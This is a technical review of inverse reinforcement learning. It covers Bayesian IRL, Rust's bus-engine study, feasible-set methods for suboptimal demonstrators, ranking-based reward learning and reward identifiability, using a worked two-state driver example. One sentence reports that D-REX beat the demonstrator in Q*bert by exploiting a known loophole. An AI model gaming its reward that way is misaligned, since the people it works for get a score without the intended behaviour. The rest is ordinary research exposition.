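Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, infers a probability distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a prior, the plausibility of each reward before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. A sampling algorithm then draws rewards from the resulting distribution. For the driver who stays far in 19 of 100 steps, an observer who knows β and starts with a flat prior should put the cost of an emergency between about 3.8 and 4.2 with 95% probability.

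Ramachandran and Amir used the ordinary Q in the softmax formula, which assumes that the agent will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. Rawat and Rust observe that Ramachandran and Amir's method therefore treats randomness as error. Using the ordinary Q makes little difference for the two-state driver, lowering the predicted share of far choices from 19% to 18%. The Bayesian view also shows that Ng and Russell's linear program had assumed a prior under which most states are likely to have a reward of zero, and that its answer is the most probable reward under that prior.

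### Speed, scale and convergence

All these methods were long limited to small problems. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) was large for its time, with over 100,000 miles of routes recorded from more than 25 taxi drivers. Rawat and Rust describe several recent advances that make much larger problems manageable.

Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrote the Bellman equation so that the observer no longer has to solve it for every guess. They report speed-ups of up to a thousand times, and their method also works when a neural network represents the reward. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues, trains one network for the action values and another for the expected value of the next state. It needs only recorded transitions, so the observer doesn't have to model how one state leads to the next. It is also the first method of its type guaranteed to reach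 the best solution, provided the networks can represent the true functions and the reward of one action in each state is known.

Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to readers of serialised fiction, using the text of the chapters as the state. They inferred how much readers valued continuing and used these estimates to compare pricing schemes. A model of transition probabilities would not have worked, because nobody can write down the probability of the next chapter's text.

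*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error of the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. The mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour also shrinks as 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for IRL gave only 1/√n. When transitions are deterministic and the agent follows the softmax model, no method can improve on the rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors. If the agent doesn't follow that model, the estimate converges at the same rate, but to the best-fitting weights, which may not be the true ones.

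### Harold Zurcher's hidden costs

Rust's bus-engine study shows what the approach can recover from real decisions. Zurcher supplied maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, and Rust estimated his model on the 104 newest, which gave 8,156 monthly observations. Replacing an engine cost about 25% more in the newer buses than in the 1975 models, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines about 57,600 miles sooner.

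In the model, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. Each month, Zurcher either keeps the engine and pays an operating cost that rises with mileage, or pays for a replacement and resets the mileage to zero. The operating cost covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Rust had no data on any of these, so he used the timing of the replacements to infer how fast their sum rises with mileage. He couldn't infer the sum itself, because a fixed monthly cost wouldn't affect the decision. The payoff shocks stand for things that Zurcher knew but the records omit, such as a driver's report that the engine was running smoothly or a lack of free service bays.

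Rust first estimated how far the buses travel each month, then used the nested fixed point to estimate the costs, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. The cost estimates are in units of the shocks, but Rust could convert them into dollars because Zurcher also supplied the price of a replacement.

| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated cost, in shock units | 11.7 | 10.1 |
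| Value of one shock unit | $810 | $746 |
| Rise in monthly operating cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |

The last row follows from Rust's estimates, although he gives $3.75 and $1.70 in the text. By these figures, Zurcher replaced the newer engines sooner because he thought their running costs rose more than twice as fast. This explanation is plausible, but the estimate for the newer buses is imprecise, with a standard error more than a third of its size.

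After the conversion, the shocks for the newer buses have a standard deviation of about $1,040 a month, while 300,000 miles of wear adds only about $235 to the monthly operating cost. In the model, mileage makes a replacement more likely, but the exact month depends mostly on factors missing from the records.

Rust checked the results by asking Zurcher which curves best described his decisions. Zurcher chose those in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. The model with operating costs proportional to mileage produces such a curve.

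Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead, by comparing his model with one in which only the current month counts. The forward-looking model fit better, with p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 ones. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the analysis of the 1975 buses from the raw data. About ten monthly observations had been in the wrong mileage category, and the p-value rose to 0.078. The data archive for a paper of the same title describes a replication of all 12 of Rust's main estimates and six tests, with p-values essentially the same as his. Rust's cost estimates are therefore reproducible, but the evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is modest for the 1975 buses.

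The question matters for prediction. Both versions of the model predict the same number of replacements at the price Zurcher paid for parts. The short-sighted version predicts many more replacements than the other at lower prices, and many fewer at higher prices. Prices had barely changed during the study, so a simple comparison of prices and replacements couldn't have shown which version was right.

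### Where softmax goes wrong

Softmax counts similar options twice. Suppose the observer splits "dropping back" into two actions, braking gently and lifting off the accelerator, with the same cost and the same result. With β = 10, the model then predicts that the driver will drop back in 33% of cruising steps instead of 19%, although only the labels have changed. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus is also offered an identical blue bus. Softmax predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, but we would expect them to still drive half the time.

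The error arises because each label gets its own independent shock, so adding a label adds another chance of a good draw. It also affects inference. If the observer records 19 far steps as an equal mixture of the two actions, the inferred cost of an emergency falls from 4.0 to 3.7. In larger problems, the soft Bellman equation gives extra value to states with many options. Bayesian IRL with the ordinary Q has the opposite bias, giving higher probability to paths with fewer branches even if their total rewards are equal.

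Another weakness is the assumption that errors are independent over time. Rust's model assumes that, once the mileage is known, this month's shocks don't help to predict next month's. He tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict the current one. It did for the newer buses (p = 0.004), but not clearly for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15). He suggested that lasting differences between buses might be the cause.

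The assumption is even less realistic on the road, where a gap takes time to close. If a typical lapse lasts five steps, the driver's 19 far steps represent only about four lapses. The range of 3.8 to 4.2 for the cost of an emergency should then be more than twice as wide. Rawat and Rust mention methods that allow shocks to persist, but these require much more computation.

Most applications assume that β is the same everywhere, but a real driver may be alert on one trip and tired on the next. Suppose the true cost of an emergency is always 4, but β is 20 when the driver is alert and 5 when tired. The alert driver drops back in about 5% of cruising steps and the tired one in 34%. An observer who assumes that β is always 10 will infer an emergency cost of 3.3 from the alert trips and about 4.4 from the tired ones. The driver seems to fear emergencies more when tired because the observer mistakes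 the extra lapses for caution.

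## Assuming a limit on suboptimality instead of a noise model

The observer can avoid the errors that a wrong β causes by not modelling how the agent makes mistakes. Instead, the observer assumes only that the agent's behaviour is at most ε worse than optimal, and keeps every reward consistent with that assumption. Kim and colleagues develop this approach for several imperfect demonstrators at once.

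### From zero slack to limited slack

An optimal agent takes only actions with zero slack. Kim and colleagues still forbid negative slack, but they allow each demonstrator k a limited amount on average:

Σ over s, a of d_k(s, a) × [ v(s) − r(s, a) − γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ] ≤ ε_k

Here d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure and the expression in brackets is the slack. With the best choice of v, the left-hand side equals the demonstrator's shortfall, or how much less reward it earns per discounted step than the best policy. Setting ε_k to zero recovers the conditions for an optimal agent.

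Each demonstrator has its own limit and feasible set, and the observer keeps only the rewards that belong to every set. Every condition is linear in r and v, so the problem is still a linear program. The rewards must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Without a fixed scale, the observer could satisfy any limit above zero by shrinking all the rewards.

### Two flawed drivers

In the two-state example, staying far costs 1, staying near costs nothing, and an emergency costs c, which is 4 but unknown to the observer. The two known costs fix the scale. The shortfalls below are discounted totals, ten times the per-step figures.

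A careless driver drops back in 19% of cruising steps, for a total cost of 1.559 + 1.795c. Always staying near would cost 2.126c and always staying far would cost 10. If the observer knows that the driver's shortfall is at most 0.3, then

1.559 + 1.795c − min(2.126c, 10) ≤ 0.3

A timid driver always stays far, and the observer knows that this driver's shortfall is at most 1.6.

| Driver | True shortfall | Assumed limit | Emergency costs that remain |
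|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.23 | 0.3 | 3.80 to 4.87 |
| Timid | 1.50 | 1.6 | 3.95 or more |
| Both together | | | 3.95 to 4.87 |

The timid driver never takes the better action, but their behaviour still raises the lower bound on the cost of an emergency. If that cost were below 3.95, always staying far would be suboptimal by more than 1.6.

More data would not narrow the final range, whereas an observer who used softmax with the right β would eventually arrive at 4. But the range holds for any pattern of lapses that keeps the overall shortfall within the limit. For example, the careless driver may drop back only when tired, or for five steps at a time.

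### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than their largest shortfall under any remaining reward. With the careless driver alone, an emergency cost of 3.80 is possible, and at that cost the timid driver's shortfall would be 1.92. A limit of 1.6 for the timid driver therefore removes some costs, while a limit of 2 would remove none.

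They also give a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. Let n be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/n. A reward of 1/n on every pair already visited and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, but the new one falls short by α/n, so a lower limit rules this reward out. The test is strict. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, its limit must be below 0.004.

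### Two recovery guarantees

Kim and colleagues measure how far the set is from the truth by its gap, which is the most that the truly best policy falls short of optimal under any remaining reward. For the two drivers, the worst remaining emergency cost is 4.87, at which always staying near looks 0.36 worse than always staying far. If the gap were zero, the truly best policy would be optimal under every remaining reward, although those rewards could still differ from the true one.

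One guarantee holds for any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures. The gap is at most the distance between this average and the best policy's occupancy measure, plus the average of the demonstrators' suboptimality limits. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all state–action pairs.

The other guarantee depends on coverage and does not require any demonstrator to behave like the best policy. A reward counts as wrong if it gives the best policy a shortfall above δ. To rule out a wrong reward, some demonstrator must be within δ of its limit under a reference reward for which the best policy is optimal. The best policy's lead over that demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under the reference reward. The demonstrator's shortfall then exceeds its limit under the wrong reward, so the observer can discard that reward. If every wrong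 reward can be discarded this way, the gap is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators is enough, and each may be competent at a different part of the task.

Coverage can't make up for loose limits, however. Suppose every limit is at least 0.1. Any reward under which the best and worst policies differ in value by only 0.1 satisfies all the constraints, even if it ranks the policies in reverse order. The gap therefore can't normally fall below the smallest limit. For the gap to be small, at least one demonstrator must do nearly as well as the best policy, though all of them may act very differently from it.

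### Do likelihood methods reward whatever is frequent?

Kim and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, even when it is a mistake. Their proof uses a single choice between two actions. Suppose one demonstrator picks the better action 99% of the time and nine others always pick the worse one. The better action makes up only 9.9% of all choices, so a maximum-entropy estimator with the same β for everyone assigns it the lower reward. The feasible-set method, given a suboptimality limit of 0.01 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, has an error of at most about 0.01. With enough bad demonstrators, the estimator's error stays large however good the best demonstrator is.

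This comparison depends on what the observer knows. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 1 places no restriction on a demonstrator, so the nine bad demonstrators don't affect the feasible set. An observer using likelihood could also ignore them by setting their β to zero, but the proof fixes β above zero.

The observer can also estimate each demonstrator's reliability from the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) does this with a softmax model in which each demonstrator has its own reward bias and amount of randomness. Estimating β alone would not help in the example, because in the best fit the nine are reliable and the good demonstrator is random. The observer would still need outside information about whom to trust.

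### Grid worlds and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where the agent must reach one corner. Each demonstrator knew how to use some portals and ignored the rest. The team recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and repeated the test on 20 random maps. The table gives the best policy's average shortfall under the inferred reward, where zero is ideal.

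| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half of the table is more interesting because no demonstrator there ever knows more than one portal. Every limit was 0.1, so the coverage guarantee alone can't explain a shortfall as small as 0.043. The rule for picking one reward from the set must also have helped, since it favours rewards that separate the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be bad. The maximum-entropy method used β = 1 for every demonstrator, and a better choice might have narrowed the difference.

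The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The measure was how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method averaged 70%, with 64% for one demonstrator and 75% for five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

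Only the feasible-set method received a baseline, a set of answers with "unknown" for every tool name. The baseline gave the method direct information that the demonstrators' most common mistake was bad. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference between the methods comes from the limits on suboptimality.

### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

Two years earlier, Poiani, Curti and colleagues studied an easier case in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the observer sees one optimal expert and several weaker ones whose suboptimality has a known limit. The optimal expert's behaviour shows that the actions it avoids are no better than the ones it takes, but not how much worse they are. If a weaker expert takes some of those actions and is known to lose little overall, that puts an upper bound on how much worse they can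 be.

This would help with the driver who always stays far because closeness has a cost. The recordings showed only that this cost is at least 0.19 per step. Suppose a second driver with the same costs always stays near, and the observer knows that this second driver's total shortfall is at most 2. The cost of closeness must then be between 0.19 and 0.44 per step.

In an example by Poiani and colleagues with two unknown rewards between 0 and 1, observing a weaker expert with a suboptimality limit of 0.5 removes a quarter of the feasible set, while observing one who behaves exactly like the optimal expert removes nothing. The observer also has to collect data from each weaker expert, and needs more if the expert takes some actions only rarely.

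### Ranking the demonstrations

Sometimes an observer can't say how far a demonstration falls short of optimal but can tell which of two is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from such rankings. The probability that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i is

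exp(R_j) / [exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)]

where R is a demonstration's total reward. This is a softmax model too, but it describes errors in the ranking rather than in the behaviour. Any strict ranking also counts against a reward of zero everywhere.

An agent trained on the T-REX reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained programs. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0, compared with 13,235. In a robot simulation, the method tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise rankings. When people ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they ranked 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the agent still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

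*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which produces the rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in the game Q\*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole. Brown and colleagues also show that each random comparison can halve the volume of possible reward weights, so seven comparisons would remove about 99% of it.

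Learning from ranked demonstrations can work much better than relying on their likelihood alone. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested both on random 6 × 6 grids with 30 flawed demonstrations. The policy learned from rankings fell short of optimal by 0.006 on average, compared with 3.158 for the policy from Bayesian IRL.

Kim and colleagues prove that a ranking method can also keep a constant error. In their example, one good demonstration and two mediocre ones each rank above a bad one, and the estimator gives the mediocre action the highest reward because it ranks higher in more comparisons. But the example omits comparisons between the good and mediocre demonstrations, and adding them would reverse the result. Their other objection seems more serious in practice. If two demonstrators are equally good overall but at different things,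 there is no strict ranking to learn from, but each can still have a limit on suboptimality.

### Where a limit could come from

The limit applies to the agent's shortfall under its true reward, which the observer doesn't know. If the limit is too small, it can exclude the truth without warning. Suppose the observer assumes that the careless driver's shortfall is at most 0.1, when it is really 0.23. The remaining emergency costs then range from 4.40 to 4.76. This interval looks more precise than the earlier one, but doesn't contain the true cost of 4.

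Poiani and colleagues derive limits on the shortfall that hold for any reward between 0 and 1. If a weaker expert has the same goal but uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, the shortfall is at most 2|γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)]. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 this gives 10, the largest possible shortfall, so the limit rules nothing out. Their formula for an expert with mistaken beliefs gives 72 for a driver who thinks the leader brakes 50% of the time instead of 30%. A third formula, based on how closely the expert's policy resembles the optimal one, gives a usable 3.8 for the careless driver, but it requires knowing the optimal policy.

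When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. This works if there is an independent measure of performance, such as lap times for racing drivers. An observer who wants to know what a commuter values usually has no such measure.

Even correct limits leave uninformative rewards in the set. A reward that is the same everywhere gives every demonstrator a shortfall of zero, so no upper limit can exclude it. The observer could exclude it with more outside knowledge, either a minimum difference in performance between two demonstrators or, as in one version of Poiani and colleagues' theory, a minimum shortfall for an expert.

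The approach also doesn't explain why the agent falls short. The timid driver's shortfall of 1.5 could come from habit, a mistaken belief about the leader or a fear of crashes, and the limit is the same in each case. The approach can't predict how often the careless driver will drop back, and it doesn't use the fact that people usually make small mistakes more often than large ones.

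## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward, even if the observer has unlimited data, the agent is risk-neutral, and its mistakes follow the softmax model exactly. The observer can work out how much better one action is than another, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

### Why mistakes are informative

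An agent that never makes mistakes reveals only inequalities. For example, if a driver always stays near the leader, we can infer only that the cost of an emergency is at most about 4.7. A softmax agent also reveals how much its actions differ in value. The driver with β = 10 drops back in 19% of cruising steps, so staying near must be better by 0.1 × log(0.81/0.19), or 0.145. This difference is harder to measure for a more reliable driver, who makes fewer mistakes.

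This extra information comes partly from the assumed noise distribution. If the driver's payoff shocks were normally distributed with the same spread, the same 19% would imply a difference of 0.16.

### One missing number per state

A problem with |S| states and |A| actions in each has |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in a state add up to 1, so a policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this leaves one free number per state. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards, but behaviour fixes only 400 combinations of them. The driver has only one action in an emergency, so that example has three rewards, one observed probability and two free numbers.

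To see what the free numbers are, subtract any amount h(s) from all the action values in state s. The differences between actions stay the same, so the softmax policy does too, and the value of the state falls by h(s). Since r(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the discounted average value of the next state, the reward that produces these new action values is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E is the average over the next state s′ after action a. This change to the reward is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. The agent receives the potential of each state on arrival and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory everything cancels except −h(starting state), which is the same for every policy.

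Conversely, if two rewards lead to the same softmax policy under the same transitions, γ and β, they differ only by a potential. Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) in economics and to Cao and colleagues, who state it in terms of entropy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to continuous states and actions.

One choice of potential is especially simple. If h is the agent's own value function V, the new reward is r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)] − V(s), which equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Under the softmax policy, this is

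r′(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s)

The logarithm of the observed policy is therefore a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. The observer can compute it without knowing the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

### Three rewards for the same driver

The table gives three sets of costs for the driver, all with β = 10 and γ = 0.9. The last three columns show how often a driver with those costs drops back, depending on how likely the leader is to brake.

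| Costs | Staying near | Staying far | Emergency | Brakes 30% of the time | Brakes 10% | Brakes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 0 | 1 | 4 | 19% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Dislike of closeness | 0.54 | 1 | 2 | 19% | 3% | 54% |
| Log-policy | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 | 19% | 19% | 19% |

The second row comes from the first by setting the potential to −2 in an emergency and 0 while cruising. This halves the penalty for an emergency and applies the other half in advance, while the driver is near the leader. Each step spent near the leader has a 0.3 chance of leading to an emergency, so the advance penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.54. If the leader brakes 30% of the time, no recording can show whether the driver dislikes closeness or only dislikes emergencies.

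The two rewards lead to different behaviour behind a leader who brakes with a different probability. The charge of 0.54 made them equivalent at a braking probability of 0.3. At 0.5 it would have to be 0.90, but a charge for closeness stays the same whoever is in front. Potential shaping was originally defined with the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts automatically to new transitions. The ambiguity does harm when the observer instead stores the average over possible next states as a fixed reward for the action.

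The log-policy reward makes every state worth exactly zero, so it doesn't matter where an action leads. A softmax agent with this reward behaves the same way under any transition probabilities. The reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly, but predicts no more about a new environment than behavioural cloning does.

Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules depend on the policies they face, so a rule fitted under one policy can't predict behaviour under another. Recovering preferences was supposed to solve Lucas's problem, but it does so only if the observer finds the right member of the shaping family.

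### Scale and discounting

So far the observer has known β and γ, but behaviour alone determines neither. The softmax policy depends on β and the reward only through their product, so the observer can't tell from choices alone whether one driver cares more than another or just chooses more consistently.

Ratios avoid this problem. If a traveller's reward includes both time and money, β multiplies both weights and cancels when the observer divides one by the other. The result is the value of time, in money per hour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, warns that this works only if time and cost aren't correlated with something unrecorded. If toll roads are also smoother, for instance, a traveller who pays for comfort will seem to value time highly.

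According to the review, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the driver's best choices, because the driver's problem never ends. If the trip ended on arrival, a bonus for every step would make longer routes more attractive.

The discount factor γ determines how much of an action's appeal the observer attributes to the future. The driver's 19% of far steps implied an emergency cost of 4.0 with γ = 0.9, but would imply 6.5 with γ = 0.5 and 3.7 with γ = 0.99. An emergency always comes one step after the choice that causes it, so a driver who discounts the future more heavily must find emergencies worse to drop back as often. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) treats γ as known because estimating it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

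### Knowing the reward of one action

The standard remedy in economics is an anchor action, meaning one action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. This supplies exactly one number per state, as many as are missing. For the anchor action a₀, the formula behind Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator becomes

V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γ × E[V(s′)] − (1/β) × log π(a₀ | s)

Everything except V is known, and the equations for all states together have exactly one solution. The observed choice probabilities then give the other action values, and hence the rewards.

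An anchor is most plausible when the agent has an outside option, such as not buying anything, whose reward it seems reasonable to set to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward over several actions in each state is also enough, even if the reward of each action is unknown. This average might come from a separate dataset that records rewards. Because the log-policy reward already fits the behaviour, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) only has to estimate the policy and then use regressions to impose the anchor or average.

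Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can fit, so a good fit is no evidence that the anchor is right. Suppose the observer correctly sets the cost of staying far to 1 but, for convenience, sets the cost of an emergency to 0. The inferred cost of closeness is then 1.08, and the model reproduces the driver's 19% exactly. But it predicts that the driver will drop back in only 7% of steps behind a leader who brakes half the time, when the true figure is 97%. The prediction is too low because emergencies cost nothing in the model and spare the driver the costs of cruising.

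### Rewards that depend only on the state

The observer can also assume that the reward depends on the state but not the action. This leaves |S| unknown rewards, and the policy often supplies more numbers than that. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption identifies the reward up to an added constant exactly when every non-constant function of the state has an expected next-step value that depends on the action taken in at least one state.

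A commuter who alternates between home and the office, and chooses only how to travel, fails this test. Adding 1 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for being at the office changes none of the commuter's choices, so no amount of data can show which place the commuter prefers. The test is simpler when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either of them in one step. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Home and the office are not linked, because the commuter never chooses between them.

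Adversarial IRL, a 2017 method, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's transitions from a learner's. It builds the potential into the classifier to separate it from the reward. Kang shows that at its optimum the method learns the log-policy reward, which still has to be split into reward and potential. The split is correct for a state-only reward if transitions are deterministic, all states are linked and training reaches the exact optimum. If transitions are random, a correct split needs a further condition, which the method can't enforce.

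Assuming a state-only reward can also give a badly wrong answer without any warning. Staying far lowers the two-state driver's reward by 1 per step, but an observer who assumes that only the state matters can't use this penalty to explain why the driver usually stays near. The only other effect of staying near is that it leads to emergencies, so the observer infers that the driver values an emergency at 0.70 more than a step of cruising. This reward reproduces the 19% exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. In problems with more actions, often no state-only reward fits the policy, and the observer would notice the misfit.

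### Watching the same preferences in different conditions

Extra data are safer than extra assumptions. If the observer sees agents with the same reward in two environments, a wrong reward survives only if it is a shaped version of the true one in both. Let the environments have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and write E₁ and E₂ for averages under their transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues ask whether two potentials, h₁ and h₂, can satisfy

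h₁(s) − γ₁ × E₁[h₁(s′)] = h₂(s) − γ₂ × E₂[h₂(s′)], for every state s and action a

The policies from the two environments together determine the reward up to a constant if every pair of shaping potentials that fits both environments includes at least one constant potential. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in the same way.

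The driver passes this test with two leaders, one who brakes 30% of the time and one who brakes 40%. If half the cost of an emergency were replaced by a cost of closeness, the closeness cost would have to be 0.54 behind the first leader and 0.72 behind the second, and a single reward can't contain both values.

However, the leaders have to differ enough in how often they brake. Suppose the observer fixes the cost of staying far at 1 and underestimates by one percentage point how often the driver drops back behind the second leader. The inferred cost of an emergency falls only from 4.0 to 3.9. If the second leader had braked 31% of the time, the same mistake would have lowered it to 3.2. Cao and colleagues give a general way to check this sensitivity before relying on the inferred cost.

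*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to agents that choose randomly according to a wider class of rules than softmax. It also notes that the recovered reward can be used to train policies for any other environment where the same reward applies. All this requires the agents to share a reward. Two drivers may have different rewards, and even one driver's reward may change in the rain because rain is unpleasant, not because it changes the chance of an emergency.

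To identify a reward, an observer can use differences in how far agents look ahead instead of differences in the environment. For example, if a patient driver and an impatient one share a reward and follow the same car, an observer who knew both discount factors could identify that reward up to a constant.

A deadline has a similar effect. Suppose the trip ends after a fixed number of steps and nothing matters afterwards. In the last step, an emergency can no longer follow, so the driver compares only the immediate costs and drops back 0.005% of the time. One step earlier, an emergency can still happen before the trip ends, and the driver drops back 69% of the time. The driver's choices in the last step reveal how much worse staying far is than staying near, and the choices one step earlier then reveal the cost of an emergency. Cao and colleagues prove that such data identify the reward up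 to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the agent can reach every state by a common deadline, and its actions lead to sufficiently varied visits. But the observer needs many complete trips, and a probability of 0.005% is very hard to estimate.

### Preferring simple rewards

If the reward can change over time, behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every state at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) deals with this by assuming that rewards are simple in one of two ways.

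Rewards may change only rarely, for example when a commuter cares about speed on the way to work and about scenery on the way home. To find the fewest changes that explain the policy, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the recorded period. It extends each stretch for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout it, then starts a new one. Minimising the number of changes is usually computationally hard, but here this procedure provably finds the minimum in polynomial time.

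Alternatively, the reward at each time may be a combination of the same few unknown features. The observer then looks for the fewest features that can explain the policy, which amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix. This problem is harder, so Shehab and colleagues use an approximation that standard optimisation software can solve.

Both methods select the simplest explanation, which is correct only if the agent's preferences are that simple. If a commuter gradually loses interest in speed during the day, either method may infer that their preferences changed just once.

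### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer can sometimes compare policies without identifying the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in value between policies are the same under every reward in the shaping family, provided the transitions and discount factor don't change. A potential shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, which cancels in a comparison. Under the true costs, always staying near is worth −8.50 and always staying far −10. Under the log-policy reward, they are worth −0.17 and −1.66. The difference is 1.50 in both cases, allowing for rounding, so the observer can tell which policy suits the driver better, and by how much, without knowing what the driver dislikes. If β is unknown, the observer can express this difference only in units of the noise.

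By the same argument, an observer can predict what the agent will do if one of its options disappears, and how much the agent will lose. Van der Laan and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for such predictions that remain valid when the policy is estimated with flexible machine learning methods. The observer can also predict the effect of a known fee or subsidy, because it changes every candidate reward by the same amount. If dropping back cost 0.05 more per step, the predicted fall would be from 19% to 12% under all three rewards in the table.

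Under a proportional change, however, the three rewards predict different behaviour. Suppose better brakes halve the cost of an emergency. The driver would then drop back in 0.3% of steps under the true costs and 2.6% under the dislike of closeness. Under the log-policy reward, the figure would stay at 19%, because that reward assigns no cost to emergencies. Economists have studied in detail which predictions are the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, for instance in Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues's *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (2021).

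### Choosing one reward from the family

Sometimes the observer has to act in a new environment with no anchor and no further data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to choose. The most common is to pick any reward that fits, without knowing whether it is right. The second is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit, but this may be overly conservative and is usually hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer a compromise, minimising the average loss over those rewards, which is the same as planning with the average of the rewards, called the centroid.

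The average depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 still makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. They therefore limit the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself, which gives every policy the same weight. The average then has a simple formula. For a softmax agent that follows the soft Bellman equation, it is the log-policy reward, up to scale and an added constant. For an exactly optimal agent, it is 1 for the action the agent takes in each visited state and 0 for the other actions.

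They prove that the best policy under the centroid is also best under the true reward in the original environment, if the model of behaviour is right. This guarantee doesn't extend to new environments. In one of their simulations, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. Planning with the centroid produces a policy that tries to repeat the agent's original actions, but an agent trying to reach a particular cell would now need the opposite actions.

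The two-state driver shows how this can lead to a worse policy. Under the centroid, the best policy is always to stay near, which is correct behind the original leader. Behind a leader who brakes half the time, the best policy under the centroid is still to stay near, but its true value is −12.4, while staying far would be worth −10.

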